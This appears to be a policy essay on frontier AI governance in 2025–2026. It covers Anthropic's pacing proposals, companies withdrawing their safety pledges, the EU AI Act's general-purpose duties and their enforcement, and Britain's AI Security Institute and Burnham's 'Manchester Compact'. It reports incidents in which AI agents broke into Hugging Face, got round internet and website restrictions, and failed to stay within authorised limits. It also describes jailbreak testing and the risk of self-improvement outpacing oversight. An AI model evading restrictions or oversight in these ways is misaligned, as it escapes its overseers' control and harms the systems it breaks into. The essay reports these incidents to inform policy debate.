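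The first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in September. It gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown Amodei what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

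He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries and their companies coordinate the pace of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, this lets other people see what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow it down. Limits on pace would depend on a US antitrust exemption so that competitors could legally discuss them.

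Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Musk did not say what xAI would do. Altman's response fits the theory of a race to the top fairly well, since he quickly matched a specific practice. It is less clear how much of the practice survived.

Amodei had said that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms that Anthropic eventually announced:

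- Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.
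- SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, but Anthropic still chooses them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but thought the companies had not fully met it. Still, the arrangement gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Within weeks, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration probably came from AI.

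In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his most specific proposal, an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to build its successor. He also wanted regulators to be able to block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but did not suggest what those levels should be. Without specified levels, people who agree on "pacing" may want very different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how anyone would enforce it.

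Supporters of a ban were unimpressed. Representative Greg Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi objected more fundamentally that Anthropic must race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he rejects a pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included those states. If he would, he and many campaigners disagree only about what is achievable.

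### Withdrawn pledges and paused training

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and now commits to holding back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for the company to make such a commitment alone while others raced ahead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), citing the Future of Life Institute's index, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges.

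Competition explains these withdrawals best, since several of the revised policies tie a company's restraint to what its rivals do. A California law may also have contributed. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy the law, so it probably didn't need to weaken its main policy to comply. The index's reviewers urged the company to restore the pledge. Bad publicity does not seem to have deterred investors, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering on record.

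OpenAI paused training within weeks of an incident for which it was responsible, after years of petitions and poor grades had not led it to do so. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused again in September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to The Wall Street Journal.

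Anthropic also halted some tests and training in August, after its own incidents. Amodei later announced in the second essay that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. No law required the delay, and competition gave Anthropic a reason to avoid it, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company was trying to set an example, and its strong model and large amount of new money put it in a good position to do so. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but probably not in response to it, because Common Dreams says the essay appeared on Monday night, after trading had finished.

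The six-week delay is also short compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. It continued other work during the delay. Amodei says dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

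Campaigners can claim some credit for the idea of slowing down, which the Future of Life Institute was promoting in 2023, when Amodei thought it premature. But they can hold him to less than they could before February. He described the delay and the other measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Critics can hold him to his statement that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, but the company itself will decide how much progress is enough.

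## Advocacy over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause training because no law required the company to keep it. The European Union's AI Act was one of the first laws to impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include these duties in its April 2021 proposal. Advocates asked for them that summer, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

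### A law about uses

The Commission wanted to regulate AI by how it was used. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens' trustworthiness, and to place strict duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) notes that a company supplying a model would only have to cooperate with those who built on it. The Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023).

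This approach suited single-purpose programs but not GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020 that could do many things. If a recruitment firm built a tool on GPT-3, the firm would be responsible for biases that only OpenAI could properly examine or correct.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021) used GPT-3 as an example, noting that it tended to associate Muslims with violence. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), a group of Cambridge academics, responded to the same consultation with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*.

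Governments were the first to change the text, in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021, and the November draft mentioned general-purpose AI only to say that putting such a system on the market did not bring it under the Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls this the first hint that governments saw a gap. Kutterer describes it as an explicit exclusion, which is closer to the wording. Neither is neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and Kutterer used to work for Microsoft.

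The institute continued its advocacy by putting general-purpose systems first in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, and devoting a separate paper to them in May. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises the argument that, because software can spread to new fields faster than the EU can pass laws, the Act should cover these systems by default and their creators should share responsibility with the European companies that use them.

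France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, similarly proposed giving developers some of the high-risk duties if others could use their systems for high-risk purposes. Governments were divided. Google told the Commission that several of the duties "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In October, ten groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, signed a letter supporting duties for developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

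The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details. Developers could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but governments had already settled the text in November.

### Parliament after ChatGPT

Dragoș Tudorache, one of two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the Act, argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover general-purpose models, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. In March 2023, he and his colleague Brando Benifei proposed classifying systems that wrote complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

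Researchers who had little sympathy for the Future of Life Institute wanted much the same rule. That April, Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute and others signed a brief against exempting the original developers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* lists 57 other signatories. In June, BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, called on regulators to investigate generative AI without waiting for the Act.

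Parliament adopted its text on 14 June. The text would require every developer of a "foundation model", Parliament's term for a general-purpose model, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. But it did not class all such models as high-risk. OpenAI had lobbied against that classification, and Weatherbed, writing in The Verge about documents obtained by TIME, reported that lawmakers had adopted some of the changes OpenAI requested.

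Companies had far more meetings with EU policymakers than their critics did. The figures below come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which drew on meetings that officials and MEPs had disclosed by that autumn.

| Meetings about AI | Total | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019–2022 | Not given | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs, 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
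| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff in 2023, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the business share of senior Commission meetings for the whole year at 78 per cent. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but classifying a few meetings differently would not remove so large an imbalance. These counts don't show what anyone asked for or whether they got it.

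Technology companies were spending €113 million a year on lobbying the EU by 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. These totals cover all subjects, from advertising to competition law. Stieffatre reports in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* that Meta, the largest spender, later reached €10 million a year. The Future of Life Institute spent about $20 million worldwide in 2025, excluding grants, so its spending in Brussels must have been lower.

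Technology companies paid for detailed lobbying on the wording of the Act. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side, with its own wording in a fourth column. Microsoft asked governments to delete the references to independent experts. In September 2023 The Future Society proposed regulating models in tiers. The next month, negotiators began to consider tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for "general purpose systems at scale".

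### France, Germany and Italy change the bargain

The Council, Parliament and the Commission hold the final negotiations, known as the trilogue, behind closed doors. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had argued for more than a year.

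France had proposed duties for developers only eighteen months earlier, but it now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral AI, which three French researchers had founded in April 2023. Little more than two months after its founding, the company's representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised the company and owned shares in it. As a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation", but by the following summer he was helping to organise a letter from 150 European companies against the Act. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

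The Future of Life Institute had anticipated the argument about competitiveness. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wrote that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide the future of European AI. This may well be right, but a minister hoping for a national champion has little reason to test the claim.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks. They dropped most of the duties Parliament wanted for all foundation models and kept binding safety duties for the most capable ones. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final text "perfectly manageable".

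### The duties and the compute threshold

A developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless a model carries "systemic risk".

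A model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Its developer must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single sums or multiplications. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

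training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

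The negotiators considered training-compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations. The highest would have excluded GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, while the lowest would have included GPT-3, which exceeded it about three hundredfold. The negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above that level at the time. Mistral's models fell below the threshold, which made the rule easier for France to accept.

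Compute is easy to calculate before training begins, but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful as developers learned to get more from smaller models and better data. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as test results or how many businesses use it. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving that uncertainty. A more precise definition might have gone out of date even faster.

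### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act specifies little about how a developer should test a model or how much risk is too much. The Commission's new AI Office left these details to a Code of Practice. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show their compliance in another way.

Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that 13 appointed experts led the work on the code and more than 1,000 people took part. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. His control was limited because the experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and had to consider comments on each.

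Safety advocates did well in the final code, published on 10 July 2025. It requires signatories to assess four dangers in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signatories must also have outside evaluators test each of these models, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

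Rights groups were less successful. Early drafts of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved that risk to an optional list. Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code partly restored the requirement by making companies consider effects on fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The public also gets less information than advocates wanted. Companies send full safety reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce risk.

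Meta called the second draft of the AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The group accused the Commission of giving large companies privileged access to the drafting. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission denied this and that the US government had written to Brussels opposing the code.

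More than twenty companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

### How much the advocates caused

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 | Code, July 2025 |
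|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | All foundation model developers assess the risks | Only developers of models with systemic risk | Considered, but not among the four mandatory risks |
| Outside experts | Must take part | Optional | Must test models, with exceptions |
| Loss of human control | Not named in the duties | Named in the Act's explanatory notes | One of the four mandatory risks |
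| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material | Summary of all content | Separate copyright chapter |

General-purpose models were on the agenda before ChatGPT was released. The Future of Life Institute had raised the problem fifteen months earlier, and the Council had already written a weak rule. It is less clear whether the advocates caused the Council to act, because Slovenia's first response was the opposite of what they wanted, and French officials could have seen the problem for themselves. The advocates probably made the discussion happen earlier and gave sympathetic governments their arguments.

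ChatGPT probably explains why Parliament went so much further than the Council, but it also took legislators who were ready to use the opportunity, as Tudorache and Benifei were. In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas reports preliminary findings, from interviews and a survey, that Parliament was responsible for much of the regime, and says that its members drew on ideas from civil society. However, people who took part in a negotiation may overrate their own side's influence.

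National industrial interests best explain what was dropped from the Act in December 2023. France proposed duties for developers and later opposed them under the same president. The timing of this reversal closely fits Mistral's founding, its access to the government and its ties to a former minister. American companies had earlier made the same arguments without persuading France.

The AI safety movement's clearest influence on the Act is the compute threshold, which was absent from Parliament's June 2023 text. Kutterer traces the idea to AI governance researchers, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example. Company staff helped write that paper, so advocates were not solely responsible for the threshold. The Act's recitals also mention models that might copy themselves or train other models, a concern that came mainly from AI governance researchers.

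The safety advocates were also fortunate that the strict rules they wanted for a handful of very large models cost European start-ups almost nothing in 2023, while duties on every foundation model would have applied to Mistral. Leading American companies were already testing for some of the dangers that worried Bengio. Without the advocates, the EU would probably still have regulated chatbots after ChatGPT, but the rules might have dealt mainly with copyright, bias and disclosure.

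### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The EU has postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, until at least December 2027, so the general-purpose duties took effect first despite being added late.

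The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, probably because the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced the requests that weekend. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

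After the summer's break-ins by AI models under test, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). In October it published draft rules under which certain investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

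*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Future Society and two other nonprofits urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers and to check what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they use. By the start of December, the Commission had announced no fines or recalls.

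Some former advocates now advise the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge academics who responded to the 2021 consultation, chairs the office's panel of 60 independent scientists. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked at The Future Society during the negotiations. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks but cannot order a recall.

The Act may also give the Commission less power over the break-ins than Regnier implied. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Commission can act if a developer later sells the same model in the EU, or if a model already on sale was involved. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own use might avoid the rules altogether.

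## The United Kingdom as a sponsor of frontier AI safety norms

Since 2023, Britain has probably done more than any other country to persuade governments that they should test the most capable AI models themselves. It has no law on frontier AI, unlike the European Union, whose Commission can fine developers. Britain has instead acted as an entrepreneurial state, a government that uses its diplomacy, money and institutions to promote a new international norm, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

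A government can do several things that Hinton or ControlAI cannot. It can invite other governments to a meeting and expect ministers to come. It can fund an institution for years without asking donors, and clear that institution's staff to see classified intelligence. It can commission reports that other states help oversee, as Britain did with the International AI Safety Report. When it chairs a forum such as the G20, it sets much of the agenda.

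### Bletchley and China's signature

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak responded to such objections by saying it was important to "engage all the world's AI powers", according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak reveals UK will establish world’s first AI safety institute*.

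China sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They agreed to study the risks together and meet again.

Five months after the extinction statement, the United States and China had both accepted the campaigners' basic premise. They are critical states for almost any limit on frontier AI. Sunak won their signatures by asking for very little. The signatories did not agree to prohibit anything, and each remained free to regulate as it liked. The next day, a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test models before release.

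Britain controlled the agenda only while it hosted the meetings. It co-hosted the next summit with South Korea, and companies made their safety commitments there. France's "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India's "AI Impact Summit" in 2026 then gave more attention to investment and the benefits of AI.

### How AISI tests models

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that companies were "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he did not plan to legislate, and asked, "How can we write laws for something we don't understand?" He was therefore offering the institute partly as an alternative to a law.

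AISI grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called AISI the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. It now has more than a hundred technical staff. It is part of a government department and has no power to compel companies to act.

A developer gives AISI access to a model, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. Staff set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its results with those of human experts. They also look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. They tell the developer what they find so it can fix the weaknesses.

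The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first overall results two years later in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's staff bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

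The government said the report was not meant to recommend policy, but AISI's tests have influenced ministers. In spring 2026, AISI assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that two ministers then published a letter urging company boards to make cybersecurity a priority. AISI had cautioned that it gave the model explicit instructions and access under controlled conditions. The ministers' advice was for businesses that might be attacked, and it put no new duty on AI developers.

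AISI's access depends on each company's consent, and some developers were slow to provide it even after promising to at Bletchley. AISI has since signed more agreements with companies, including one for research with Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If American companies stopped cooperating, AISI could still use open models to estimate what those companies' systems could do about half a year earlier. But it would learn little about the companies' unreleased models, which worry its scientists most.

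### Other countries copy the institute

The United States announced its own safety institute during the week of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. In November 2024, representatives of nine countries and the EU gathered in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. China was not a member, but a contributor to LabourList credits the UK's AISI with inspiring a Chinese network of AI safety organisations.

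These institutes are better evidence of a new norm than the Bletchley Declaration, because governments had to spend money and hire people to create them. Their work varies, though, and a small office that publishes guidance is much easier to set up than a laboratory that can test a frontier model. The network has also changed its emphasis. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when describing the members' efforts to agree on how to run evaluations. The network had dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs.

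### Paris, a new name and a missing bill

Britain's enthusiasm for safety norms faded in 2025. In February, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

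It is unclear whether this refusal was a retreat. The Paris statement dealt much less with catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. A government that wanted stronger commitments might also have refused to sign. But Britain proposed no stronger statement, and its refusal aligned it with an American administration that was openly hostile to the subject of AI safety. Vice-President JD Vance had just told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

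A few days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, sent to Parliament that year, he warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them. The change therefore disappointed people worried about discrimination more than those worried about superintelligence.

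The delay of the frontier AI bill did more damage. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" but named no bill. In November, Kyle said a bill would come the following year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. That June, they postponed it for at least another year.

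In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen says the government soon abandoned the promise for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" bill. He suspects that American technology companies had captured British policy. He has no direct proof, and ministers who badly wanted investment had reason enough to avoid upsetting the companies. AISI still has no legal right to see a model.

### Burnham's change of mind

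Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and at first took little interest in AI. A week later he posted a video captioned "Can AI build a train?", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico reporting. He has admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own minister in the cabinet.

The Hugging Face breach became public the same month. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The chair was also concerned that Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, had taken a global lobbying job.

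Later that month Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. British officials had told companies they expected full visibility of new models and might legislate to get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a more detailed speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state had people who could enforce them.

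The comparison supports Narayan's point that a law is useless without expertise. But the four inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission and make rules that he had to obey, and AISI has neither power, though it has far more experts.

Narayan described how an OpenAI agent looking for information about Australia's spending on medicines had got round the restrictions on a government website without being told to. LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* quotes his warning that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would also breach Britain's defences.

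The measures announced that day were mostly about preparing for such attacks. The government would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. Two pilots had already found and fixed more than 1,000 weaknesses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would plan how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from systems that evade human oversight. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but did not say what would happen to a company that released one anyway.

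### AISI's letter on recursive self-improvement

In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible.

On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He asked AISI to publish it the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control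 them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from AISI's hacking tests. In 2025 AISI found that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them about 5.3 times as long. This is good evidence that models are improving faster at hacking, but only indirect evidence about whether they could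 improve themselves without people, since AI research also involves choosing problems and judging results.

The warning is more persuasive from AISI's directors than a similar one would be from a company, because taxpayers fund AISI and critics can't easily accuse it of trying to raise a share price. But AISI is not independent of ministers, and Burnham published its letter on the day he wanted support for a diplomatic initiative.

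### The Manchester Compact

Burnham presented his plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The guardrails below come from *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

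| Guardrail | What Britain has at home |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | AISI's research on human control; no duty on frontier developers |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Voluntary disclosure; ministers are considering how to report incidents and near misses |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | AISI tests models by agreement with the company |
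| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Bans on some uses, such as sexual deepfakes; money for cyber defence |

The government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill covers organisations that might be attacked, but Burnham has not proposed a similar duty for the companies that train AI models.

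The compact contains no red line so far. The principle that people must always keep control of AI could become one if governments agreed on what it forbids. For example, they might require a person to approve each change an AI system makes to its successor, or require only that a company keep an off-switch. Companies could meet the second requirement while automating nearly all their research.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups whose principles each country then put into practice. He praised this method in the UN speech reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). But in 2008 banks had already failed, and President George W. Bush called the first leaders' meeting. Burnham has to ask for cooperation before a comparable disaster, and from an American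 president who does not want rules.

The timetable is also slow. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, but Politico's sources expected little of substance there. They thought Burnham would begin private talks instead, and few of them knew what form the compact would take. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders met in November 2027 to act. If AISI's doubling time of under five months held, models could by then complete cyber tasks more than five times as long as they can today.

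Early reactions were mostly about Burnham's conversion. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times on his "steep" learning curve. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Robert Booth of The Guardian compared the role Burnham wants with Harold Macmillan's as go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped bring about the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, but both superpowers wanted one by then.

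### Expertise without a law

The American counterpart of AISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, so AISI must receive about $80 million. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much relative to national income. The comparison exaggerates the difference in expertise, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also study AI.

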